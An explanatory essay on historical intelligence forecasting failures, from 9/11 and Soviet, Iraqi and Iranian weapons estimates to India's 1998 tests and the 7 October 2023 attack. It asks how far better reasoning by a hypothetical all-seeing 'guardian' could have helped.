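- In 1995 a man who had plotted to bomb airliners told the Philippine police that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into the headquarters of the CIA, the American foreign intelligence agency.
- In August 1998 American intelligence heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, but could not confirm it.
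- In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. He credited Tom Clancy's novels more than intelligence warnings for the idea.
- The military's air defense command considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, and dropped it as too unrealistic and too distracting.

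In August 1999, analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration listed a suicide hijacking among the things bin Laden might attempt, but judged it unlikely because it would leave no opportunity to negotiate the release of prisoners. This was a sensible inference, since most earlier hijackers had wanted to bargain, but al Qaeda did not.

The Commission found that nobody had worked out what preparations such an attack would require. It argues that analysts who took the attackers' point of view would soon have noticed that al Qaeda needed a suicidal member who could fly a large jet. They could then have asked the FBI, which handles domestic intelligence, to report extremists who were learning to fly. In July 2001 an FBI report from Arizona described possible terrorist interest in flight training, and in August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at a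 flight school. CIA leaders received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the warnings.

Agencies also failed to combine what they knew about two of the future hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. In January 2000 the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had records that would have revealed Hazmi's full name, and the State Department had a record of his US visa. Nobody asked either agency to check. The two men landed in Los Angeles on 15 January, and the CIA did not tell the FBI. The agencies mainly needed to search their files and share the results, so a guardian with access to all their records would probably have done much better.

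The 9/11 Commission doubts that putting two of the hijackers on a watchlist would have been enough to prevent the attacks, since neither was a pilot and al Qaeda adapted when some of its members failed to enter the country. Richard Clarke said that even immediate action on his advice in 2001 would not have stopped the plot. He also thought that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of warnings. People who know how the plot ended can easily pick out the few reports that mattered, but an analyst at the time would also have had to consider plots that never happened.

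### Plots missing from the record

In December 1999 Jordanian police arrested 16 al Qaeda members who were planning several bombings, and an American customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border, apparently to attack Los Angeles airport. The 9/11 Commission describes those weeks as the one period when the whole government seemed to act together against terrorism. Because these plots failed, they add no deaths to the statistics researchers use to make forecasts.

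Clauset and Woodard note that their data include only attacks that happened, so their probabilities assume that prevention continues as before. Suppose two countries each suffer ten attacks a year, but the police stop 80 percent of plots in one and 20 percent in the other. The first has 50 plots a year and the second 12 or 13. A forecaster who sees only the attacks would call the countries equally dangerous, and would be badly wrong if the first halved its police force. Prevention may also distort the recorded sizes of attacks. If a plot to kill thousands needs more people and time than a shooting, the police probably stop a larger share of such plots, and the heavy tail of attack sizes would be thinner in the record than in the plotters' plans.

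Adding foiled plots to the record of terrorist attacks would correct only part of its bias. Some of those plots would have collapsed without police intervention, and in others an undercover agent supplied much of the plan. Nobody can count the plots that people abandoned because of countermeasures such as metal detectors. A monitoring system with access to people's messages could learn more about abandoned plots, but if it were trained on plotters the police have caught, it would mostly learn to recognise the kind police already catch.

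## The record of forecasting state weapons programs

A government that wants nuclear weapons needs uranium, factories and usually years of work, which gives forecasters much more to observe than a terrorist cell that may need only a rented house. Governments have also declassified many of their old forecasts, so researchers can compare them with what archives, inspectors and defectors have since revealed about the programs.

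Intelligence agencies call a forecast of a state's weapons program an *estimate*. It may cover the country's technical capacity to build a weapon, its leader's decision to build one, and the date when the weapon will be ready. Analysts can be right about one of these and wrong about another. They have made errors because they lacked data, because they reasoned badly from the data they had, or because the leader had not yet made the decision they were trying to forecast. More computing power by itself would help only with bad reasoning.

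| Program and date of the forecast | What officials expected | What people learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear bomb, 1948–49 | First bomb most likely in mid-1953 | First test on 29 August 1949 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1963 | 15 or 20 nuclear states by 1975, unless diplomacy succeeded | Six or seven by 1975 |
| Chinese nuclear bomb, August 1964 | Probably no test before the end of 1964 | First test on 16 October 1964 |
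| Soviet biological weapons, 1980s | Some illegal work | A program with tens of thousands of staff |
| Iraqi nuclear program, 1990 | A few important sites | More than 20 sites |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | Chemical and biological stockpiles, and probably a nuclear bomb within the decade | No stockpiles, and no nuclear program since 1991 |
| Syrian nuclear program, before 2007 | No reactor identified | A reactor close to completion |
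| North Korean uranium enrichment, 2002 | A plant that might work by mid-decade | A hall of centrifuges, shown to Americans in 2010 |
| Iranian nuclear program, 2007 | Weapons work halted in 2003; enough uranium for a bomb possible between 2010 and 2015 | No known bomb by June 2026, but a large stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium |

Most of these cases are well known because somebody made a serious mistake, so the table makes analysts look worse than they usually were.

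### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

American analysts had been forecasting the date of the first Soviet bomb for almost three years when it exploded. According to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), in October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they called mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable one, and they repeated this five days before the test. According to the National Security Archive, a paper written after the test, three days before President Harry Truman announced it, still gave mid-1953. Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted it would take the Soviets 20 years, and Truman thought they would never do it, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

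The analysts were right that Stalin had decided to build a bomb, but they underestimated his uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the supply elsewhere, so the analysts concluded that a uranium shortage would hold the program back. But the Soviets were already mining poorer, usable ore in the Urals.

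There was evidence that the Soviet Union was not short of uranium. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to extract uranium metal, and there was no other plausible use for so much of it. The analysts calculated that 30 tons was enough to produce 60 tons of uranium. But they trusted the geological surveys more, and in June 1947 they wrote that the known reserves could not support a project of that size and that the program was probably going badly.

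They explained away a later sign in much the same way. A July 1949 estimate, published by the National Security Archive, mentions evidence that the Soviets had completed a plant for extracting plutonium, the other material used in bombs. The analysts suggested that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

Steury blames several things, including that analysts with scientific backgrounds preferred geological measurements to reports from spies. They also based their estimate of the Soviet timeline on the American project, although the Soviets had spies inside that project, had German experts, and knew that a bomb could work. Steury observes that the forecast became more precise but less accurate as the analysts refined it.

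The forecast of the first Soviet atomic test is the clearest case in which better reasoning alone would have helped. A guardian with the same files could have asked which was more likely to be wrong, a survey made before the war or a month's records of calcium shipments. It would probably have made the forecast date earlier by a year or more. It could not have worked out the exact date, 29 August 1949, from the amount of calcium shipped. The files also had gaps, and some of what they contained made a late date look more plausible. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* shows that in 1948 the analysts had learned that Soviet leaders were upset about slow progress the previous summer.

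Fifteen years later American analysts made a similar mistake about China. Their July 1963 forecast was good. They expected a first test in late 1964 or 1965 if China ran into ordinary difficulties, according to the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963). In August 1964 they used new photographs of a test site at Lop Nor, in western China, to estimate that it would be ready in about two months, which was almost exactly right. But in the same estimate, reproduced by the State Department (1964), they concluded that the test would probably not happen before the end of the year because China would not have enough material for a bomb.

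American analysts expected China to build a plutonium bomb and had found only one reactor that could make plutonium. China used enriched uranium instead. The analysts had photographed the plant that produced it, but they lacked data on its output and thought it could not yet make enriched uranium. As in 1949, they also had a visible sign that the program was further along, but they gave more weight to their own count of the available material. The State Department's *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (1964) shows that the CIA reconsidered as the test approached. At the end of September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly that China might test a bomb soon.

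*Memorandum of Discussion at Luncheon* (McCone, 1964) records an argument about sending a spy plane over Lop Nor. John McCone, who ran the CIA, wanted the flight. Rusk answered that the test was inevitable and that he knew of nothing he would do differently if he knew its date. A guardian that meant to stop a program would care more about the date than Rusk did, since it would need to act in time. But it would first need to know that the leader had decided to build a bomb, and the estimates for both countries were correct about that.

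### Iraq in 1990 and 2002

American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991. After the war, United Nations inspectors found more than 20. As the Heritage Foundation complains in *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat*, American intelligence had missed major parts of the program. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had inspected Iraq regularly and reported nothing wrong. Its inspectors checked the materials Iraq had declared, while Iraq did the secret work elsewhere, sometimes in nearby buildings.

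One reason outsiders missed so much is that Iraq was enriching uranium with *calutrons*, large magnetic devices that the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as wasteful. Western governments watched for purchases of parts for centrifuges, the more modern method. An analyst might have thought of calutrons, because the old American designs were public, but would still have had to search for buildings with an unusual electricity supply. The inspectors learned what to look for from a defector, and in June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying the equipment away.

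This experience made American analysts less willing to believe that Iraq had nothing to hide. In October 2002 they estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, had restarted its nuclear program, and would probably have a nuclear bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the 2003 invasion, an American survey group searched the country for more than a year, found no stockpiles, and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraqi weapons.

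The errors had several causes. Inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, so the analysts had little recent data, and some of what they had came from an Iraqi refugee in Germany who invented his account of mobile biological laboratories. The analysts also reasoned badly. The CIA decided that aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for centrifuges, although the US government's own centrifuge experts, at the Department of Energy, thought they were more likely for rockets. Saddam Hussein also had reasons to be vague. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of three countries' intelligence agencies, mentions that he wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons.

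The analysts also tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that Iraq has a hidden program. She thinks inspectors would have a 30 percent chance of finding nothing if the program exists and a 95 percent chance if it does not. When they find nothing, her confidence should fall to 56 percent, and a second, independent inspection that finds nothing should lower it to about 29 percent. But if she assumes Iraq hides things so well that inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding nothing either way, her confidence stays at 80 percent however many inspections find nothing.

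A better reasoner would have noticed that this assumption made the theory impossible to test. It would probably have reported in October 2002 that the evidence was weak, a great improvement on what the agencies wrote. But it would have needed the inspectors' findings to say with confidence that there was no program. Inspectors returned that November, and in March 2003, two weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program.

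### Programs that outsiders saw late

The Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 that banned biological weapons, and soon afterwards it began a vast secret program to develop them. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a leak and said so in 1980, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible until researchers could investigate in the city in 1992.

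Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a senior manager, moved to the United States in 1992. They described a network of tens of thousands of employees, much of it disguised as civilian medical research, that had worked on plague and smallpox. Satellites had photographed many of the buildings but could not show whether the work inside was medical.

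So American officials were broadly right about the decision to break the treaty but badly underestimated the capacity that resulted. More calculation probably would not have corrected the underestimate. A guardian might have estimated the number of staff by counting buildings, flats and trained microbiologists whose names had vanished from journals. This could have shown that something large existed, but probably not what was in the freezers.

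Syria began building a plutonium-producing reactor in the desert near the Euphrates in about 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts saw signs of nuclear dealings between the two countries and noticed the building in satellite photographs, but after years of watching they could not tell from its plain exterior what it was for. In the spring of 2007 Israel obtained a few dozen photographs from inside the building, which showed that it was a reactor, and bombed it that September. In April 2008 American officials said they had high confidence that the building had been a reactor but, on the physical evidence, low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium.

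In North Korea's case, sceptics went too far. In 2002 the United States accused the country of secretly enriching uranium, and the CIA told Congress that a plant under construction might be making material for two or more bombs a year by the middle of the decade. The evidence was mostly about purchases, and by 2007 officials were less sure. According to Koch, in *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery (then Montgomery-Amo) argued in 2010 that the accusation looked dubious. Some experts pointed out that a country can own centrifuges without having a working enrichment program. In November 2010, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a modern hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges.

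North Korea's capacity therefore existed by 2010, though nobody outside the country seems to know when it began, so the 2002 date may have been too early. The country then developed missiles sooner than expected, and in 2017 it tested some that could apparently reach the United States. WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea’s Nuclear Strides* reports that officials had assumed North Korea would need about as long to master rockets as other countries had. Their predecessors had also relied on other countries' histories to forecast the Soviet bomb.

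### How far nuclear weapons would spread

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were six, five declared nuclear states and Israel, which had never admitted to having the bomb. Counting India, which had tested a device, there were seven. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, not including South Africa, which built six bombs and later dismantled them.

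Kennedy had said that this would happen "unless we are successful", and the United States then worked to prevent it. It promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and pressed allies such as Taiwan and South Korea to give up their plans. His warning may have been partly self-defeating. It also seems to have assumed that most countries able to build a bomb would want one. In the early 1960s, Canada, Sweden, West Germany and Japan all had the necessary industry or would soon have it, and none built a bomb.

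American analysts had made this mistake themselves and mostly corrected it before Kennedy spoke. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined what secret estimates from 1957 to 1966 had said about other countries' nuclear intentions. He counted a forecast as correct if the analysts gave an event more than an even chance and it happened, or less than an even chance and it didn't. Nearly 80 percent were correct. His *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation* gives the details:

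| Year | Forecasts that could be scored | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 18 | 39% |
| 1958 | 25 | 56% |
| 1960 | 36 | 92% |
| 1961 | 32 | 81% |
| 1963 | 27 | 85% |

In 1957 and 1958 analysts made 14 forecasts that treated the event as certain, and only six came true. From 1960 to 1966, 29 of 31 such forecasts came true. For the countries that American intelligence had singled out as targets in 1958, the Brier score improved from 0.520 to 0.065. Using the base rate would have scored 0.243 in the first period and 0.230 in the second, so the early forecasts were much worse than the base rate and the later ones were far better.

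Miller concluded that the forecasts improved because the analysts learned from their early failures. He also considered better sensors as an explanation, since the United States began using its Corona spy satellites in 1959. But Corona photographed nuclear programs in places such as China, India and Israel, while the forecasts improved most for countries such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden. If he is right, reasoning made a difference, and a guardian might learn the same lesson faster. But the analysts had the advantage of seeing their early errors within a few years, because the countries were mostly open societies where people argued about nuclear weapons in public.

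The figures have weaknesses. The 199 scored forecasts are not independent, since 20 concern West Germany and another 20 Japan. A further 54 forecasts were too vague to score. Forecasts usually covered ten years. When analysts committed to a shorter period, they were about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct, after adjustment for other differences. A forecast with a deadline can also be right by luck. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years, and India's first test came four months after that period ended.

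Montgomery and Adam Mount reached a gloomier conclusion in the best-known study of these errors, published in 2014. Its conference version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that the United States overestimated these programs much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. According to Koch, Montgomery later counted nine of the 16 as overestimated, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery and Mount tested explanations based on policy, culture, organizations and institutions, and concluded that policy was the main cause. For example, Montgomery noted that warnings about North Korea became more alarming after 2001 as American policy towards it hardened.

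This contradicts Miller less than it seems to. Miller scored forecasts of what countries would choose, including many countries that never tried to build a bomb, for which "no" was an easy and correct answer. Montgomery and Mount looked only at countries that are thought to have tried, and assessed how well analysts judged their progress. The evidence that policy caused the errors is also hard to interpret, because US policy towards North Korea hardened partly in response to new intelligence about centrifuges from Pakistan, so intelligence and policy may have influenced each other. To the extent that the errors came from analysts pleasing their superiors, a guardian without superiors would avoid them without extra computing power.

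Intelligence agencies in different countries had similar records. A researcher writing in Good Authority found that American and British estimates of nuclear programs were right more than 90 percent of the time. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German estimates of the Indian and Argentine programs, and finds that clear overestimates were a minority. The agencies' estimates did not mention Argentina's secret uranium enrichment plant before the country's president announced it in 1983. A former Argentine official claimed that when an American diplomat asked to inspect the plant, his hosts camouflaged everything and he learned nothing. Although the agencies missed a large part of Argentina's nuclear capacity, they mostly judged, correctly, that it had no active weapons program, perhaps because its motives were easier to work out than its facilities.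 Argentina faced no nuclear rival and had little use for a bomb.

Researchers have also used statistical models to predict proliferation. *PNNL 20492*, a report from an American government laboratory, finds that the laboratory's model did better with technical and social factors together than with either alone. But Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, point out that even the dates on which programs began and ended are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely check whether different dates would change their results. Only about 25 states have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, and ten have succeeded. A computer can fit millions of models to so few cases, and many will match the past equally well but disagree about the next country.

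### Iran and decisions that nobody has made

In 2005 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. In December 2007 they published a summary of a new estimate, in which they judged with equally high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons work in the autumn of 2003. Their view changed mainly because they had obtained new information. The 2007 judgment has held up fairly well. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and that there were no credible signs of weapons work after 2009.

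The 2007 estimate also said that Iran would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015, and that the agencies did not know whether it intended to build one. Iran mastered enrichment in that period but did not make weapons-grade uranium, and in 2015 it accepted limits on its program in exchange for sanctions relief. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from that agreement in 2018, a decision that analysts could hardly have foreseen in 2007, before the agreement existed. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent usually needed for a weapon. These events do not show that the forecast of Iran's capacity was wrong, because it was a forecast of what Iran could do if it chose to.

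Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium at the time and said it could no longer keep track of the stock, TRT World reported that November. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that the stock had probably survived. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular activity at the bombed sites, and inspectors did not know its purpose, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). In June 2026 the IAEA still could not give the stock's size, composition or location, All Israel News reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the stock was enough for as many as ten weapons. It also reported on 24 June that Iran was still keeping inspectors out of its enrichment sites, although the agency's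 head, Rafael Grossi, insisted that inspections would happen.

More computing power would do little to reveal where the uranium is or whether Iran will build a bomb. Some Iranians know where the uranium is, but a guardian would need a source, a sensor or an inspector to find out. The researcher in Good Authority notes that leaders themselves may not know whether they will build nuclear weapons, or how fast. A guardian could still estimate the chances from what Iran's leaders want and fear, and revise that estimate after each strike or round of talks. It would also have to allow for its own effect on the decision, since leaders who learned that it expected them to build a bomb might expect another attack and hurry to build one.

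## Hiding from an observer whose sensors are known

A government that expects others to act on forecasts about it has a reason to hide its preparations, and hiding is much easier when it knows which sensors are watching. Intelligence officers call the methods *denial and deception*. Denial means hiding true signs, for example by covering a shaft before a satellite passes over. Deception means showing false signs, such as a busy missile range far from the real site.

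### What a quiet photograph is worth

To interpret a picture correctly, an observer has to ask how likely the same picture would be if nothing were going on. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a country is preparing a nuclear test, and assumes it would do nothing to hide the preparations. Preparations would show up in satellite photographs 90 percent of the time, and ordinary maintenance at the site would produce similar signs 10 percent of the time. If the photographs show nothing unusual, she should lower her estimate to about 3 percent.

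If the country learns which signs she looks for and removes most of them, its preparations would show up only 15 percent of the time, and the same quiet photographs should lower her estimate only to 19 percent. The photographs are now almost worthless as evidence, but they look the same as before, so an analyst who doesn't know what the country has learned will still arrive at 3 percent.

More computing power might help an observer find a faint difference that people had overlooked between hidden preparations and maintenance. But if both produce the same photograph, no analysis of it can tell them apart.

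A lack of evidence is not enough to conclude that the other side is hiding something. In 2002, analysts wrongly treated the lack of evidence of Iraqi weapons programs as a sign of good concealment. An analyst needs a separate reason to believe that the other side knows her sensors. The United States had such a reason before India's 1998 nuclear tests, because it had shown India what its satellites could see.

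### India's first test

In the winter of 1971–72 several sources told American intelligence that India was about to test a nuclear device. Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* describes a note of 14 January 1972 in which State Department analysts pointed out that India could easily use an underground site that would be hard to discover, such as an abandoned mine. Since the United States was making only a modest effort to collect intelligence on the subject, they thought an Indian attempt to conceal the preparations "may well succeed". Canadian officials, who knew India's nuclear scientists well, thought India could not go ahead without giving some sign.

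That June a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the Americans that India had decided to test a device in the Thar Desert. He was right about the place and nearly right about the decision, but his report carried little weight because it was not his ministry's official view. In August American intelligence agencies put the chances of an Indian decision to test at "roughly even". Prime Minister Indira Gandhi seems to have approved the final preparations a month later. In January 1974 the American embassy thought an early test was less likely than in previous years, partly because of India's economic problems. India exploded its first device on 18 May.

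The official review, the Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), blamed the subject's low priority and poor communication between intelligence collectors and analysts. Analysts had requested satellite photographs, but nobody asked the government's photo interpreters to study them. The reviewers also thought the August 1972 estimate should have been 60–40 in favour of a decision to test. That would have been a better forecast, but it would not have predicted when the test would happen.

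### The photograph that taught India what to hide

In late 1995 American satellites photographed activity at Pokhran, the site of India's 1974 nuclear test. Documents collected by Burr (2013) show officials puzzling over cables on the ground that changed shape from one photograph to the next. In one email, an official called the evidence "clear as mud". In December the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a senior Indian official a satellite photograph and warned him that a test would backfire. President Bill Clinton also telephoned the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, and India did not test.

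Nobody can be sure that the warning prevented a test. In January 1996 a State Department analyst suggested that Rao was allowing his scientists to prepare for a test without authorizing one, and Burr says this is what happened. If so, the United States may have revealed its evidence to stop a test that Rao would not have ordered.

Atal Bihari Vajpayee, leader of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), had fewer doubts. In 1996 he authorized test preparations as prime minister, but his government fell after less than two weeks. The BJP returned to power in March 1998, having promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons" (Best, 1998, *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*).

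Clark (2021) argues in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* that the protest of 1995 had shown India which signs American photo analysts relied on. In 1998 the engineers worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual place by dawn. Visiting scientists dressed as soldiers, and even some senior ministers did not know of the plan. AP reported that in 20 recent high-level contacts with Americans, Indian officials had denied any immediate plans to test. India exploded three devices on 11 May and announced two more tests on 13 May.

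Clark also repeats a claim that India diverted the satellites from Pokhran by making a missile range more than a thousand miles away look busy. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official review, gave this claim little credence. It also fits poorly with reports that satellites photographed Pokhran in the last few days before the tests.

### The Jeremiah review

CIA director George Tenet gave Jeremiah ten days to find out why nobody had predicted the tests. The report remains secret, but Jeremiah explained his findings at a press conference, which the CIA (1998) transcribed. When a reporter asked how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much was an Indian success, Jeremiah said the two were "about equal."

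Jeremiah thought the main American error was to assume that Indian politicians would behave like Western ones. Officials expected the BJP to drop its campaign promise once it was in office and saw what a test would cost India in trade and aid. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, adds that India had come close to testing several times and pulled back, which may have made another retreat seem likely. Less than a month before the tests, a CIA paper suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent. Jeremiah pointed out that the BJP had reason to hurry, because its previous government had lasted only 13 days.

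The agencies also had too few people to read all their photographs. One analyst worked regularly on the problem. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, recalls in a book chapter on the Brookings website (2016) that on the morning of the tests he skipped a newspaper feature about India because the country was so far from his mind. After the tests, Jeremiah had ten analysts spend five days reviewing everything the satellites had recorded. They found signs that might have raised suspicion of a test, but similar activity had gone on at Pokhran throughout the 1990s, and the analysts already knew that India had tested.

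Two accounts of the last hours before the Pokhran tests, both based on Washington Post reporting, agree that a satellite took a revealing photograph but differ on when an analyst saw it. CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?* reports that the satellite took it about six hours before the explosions and that no analyst saw it until the working day began. Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998) reports that an analyst noticed shortly after three in the morning that fences had been removed, but that experienced officers took nearly five hours to arrive. The explosions came at about a quarter past six, Washington time.

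The table separates the evidence that an untiring reader could have used from the evidence that nobody had.

| Evidence | What happened | Would untiring attention have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The BJP's election promise | Officials discounted it | Only with a better understanding of the BJP |
| A photograph of bulldozers on 8 May | The activity resembled earlier work at the site | Perhaps |
| The photograph from the last night | Nobody senior reviewed it in time | Yes, by a few hours |
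| Work that India did out of the satellites' sight | No photograph showed it | No |
| The decision itself | The CIA had no spy who knew of it | No |

Even a few days of warning might not have stopped India's tests. Jeremiah doubted that the United States could have talked India out of them, and Pakistan's response supports him. Pakistan went ahead with its own tests even though American officials had followed its preparations closely and seen no deception, and Clinton had spoken to its prime minister about five times, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Pentagon Spokesman Daily Briefing May 28* (1998). The 1995 warning may have seemed to work because it reached a leader who was still undecided.

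### The Hamas attack of October 7, 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and abducting more than 250. Most of what is known about the warning signs comes from journalists and from the Israeli army's inquiries into its own conduct. JNS's *Oct. 7 was ‘preventable failure,’ but there was ‘absolutely no betrayal’* reports that Israel has not set up an independent state commission, and that its High Court has given the government until 15 January 2027 to say how it will investigate.

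Hamas kept the date of its October 2023 attack secret from almost everybody, including most of its own fighters, but it hid its general plan much less well. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas battle plan more than a year before the attack. The plan described a barrage of rockets, drones that would disable the cameras and remote-controlled guns along the border, and a mass assault through the fence. Israeli officers thought such an attack was beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas had rehearsed something very similar, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

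Hamas also gave a false impression of its intentions. It stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and a smaller Gazan group, in August 2022 and May 2023, and it seemed interested in work permits for Gazans. Hamas leaders later described this restraint as a deliberate trick. Their account suits them, as Sadat's claim about the alert of May 1973 suited him, so it doesn't settle whether they planned the deception.

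On the night before Hamas's October 7 attack, at least five signs reached Israeli intelligence, according to ynetnews' *October 7*. Dozens of SIM cards became active across Gaza, rocket units moved in unusual ways, and Hamas redeployed its anti-tank forces. Senior Hamas officials behaved suspiciously, and the group's military chief, Mohammed Deif, entered an underground emergency shelter. Officers played down each sign with a separate explanation.

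A rough calculation shows why this was a mistake. Suppose each sign is three times as likely on the night before an attack as on an ordinary night, and the chance of a major attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000. A single sign raises the chance to only 0.03 percent, which an officer could reasonably ignore. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 243 and raise the chance to about 2.4 percent. An officer who had taken the captured plan seriously might have started from 1 in 500, and the same five signs would have raised the chance to about 33 percent. Either figure would justify waking the soldiers on the border.

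The signs were not fully independent, though, because a single Hamas exercise or a fear of Israeli air strikes could have produced several of them. Nobody seems to have published how often similar combinations appeared on nights when nothing happened, so the true figure could be much lower. A guardian with access to the army's records could have counted those nights in seconds, and it would have combined the signs without being tired or afraid of a senior officer. October 7 is therefore much better evidence than Pokhran that more analysis of existing data could have prevented a surprise.

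Israel's former chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, says the October 7 attack was preventable, and that the leadership put Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, ahead of Hamas because it believed Hamas did not want a major war. JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7*, by a retired intelligence officer, says the agencies misunderstood Hamas's strategy, its ability to mount a large ground assault and its view of its own strength. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, compares the failure with that of 1973 and blames groupthink, contempt for the enemy and overconfidence in technology.

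Hamas also knew which sensors it had to destroy. According to ynetnews' *IDF probe*, which describes the army's inquiry into the battle around the border outpost Paga, Hamas struck the sector's intelligence-gathering systems as the attack began. The troops had mostly prepared for disturbances along the fence and had never trained for a large raid, and 18 of them died in the area. A larger garrison that had trained for a raid would have helped even if nobody had forecast this one.

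### Ukraine's strikes on Russian air bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with small drones launched from trucks parked nearby. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that the attack had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten.

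The drones travelled inside wooden cabins on ordinary trucks, whose drivers apparently didn't know what they were carrying. Zelensky said the operation took more than a year and a half to prepare. Ukraine had to hide the purpose of the cargo and of the people who arranged it, but it didn't need to hide the trucks, because trucks carrying cabins are common on Russian roads.

Russia already knew that Ukraine wanted to destroy its bombers. After Ukrainian drones attacked bomber bases in December 2022, Russia moved some aircraft farther from the front, which protected them from drones launched in Ukraine. Russian air defenses also watched for aircraft crossing the border. The drones in the later attack took off only a few kilometres from their targets, so Ukraine avoided Russia's main sensors without having to fool them.

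Russia has published no inquiry, so outsiders don't know whether its security services saw and misread any sign of the operation. But in 2023 Ukraine's military intelligence chief said that drones which hit an air base at Pskov had taken off from inside Russia. An analyst who believed him could have predicted that Ukraine might try this again on a larger scale, but probably not the date or the use of trucks.

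A defender with access to Russia's freight records and road cameras might have noticed that a few new companies were sending similar cargoes towards bomber bases. But it would first have had to think of looking for that pattern, and then to rule out the innocent companies that fit it. Many of the bombers stood in the open, where Ukraine could find them in satellite photographs. Hangars strong enough to stop small drones would have protected the aircraft even if nobody had predicted the attack.

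### How often deception works

These cases are famous because the observers failed, so they can't show how often hiding succeeds. The American scholar Barton Whaley tried to measure this in *Stratagem*, finished in 1969. For battles and campaigns from 1914 onwards, he recorded whether the attacker used deception and whether the defender was surprised. Attackers who used deception achieved surprise roughly nine times in ten, far more often than those who did not. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote about how analysts think, used Whaley's data to argue that deception works best when it supports what the victim already believes. The deceivers had relied on existing beliefs in about four cases out of five. India and Hamas both benefited from such beliefs.

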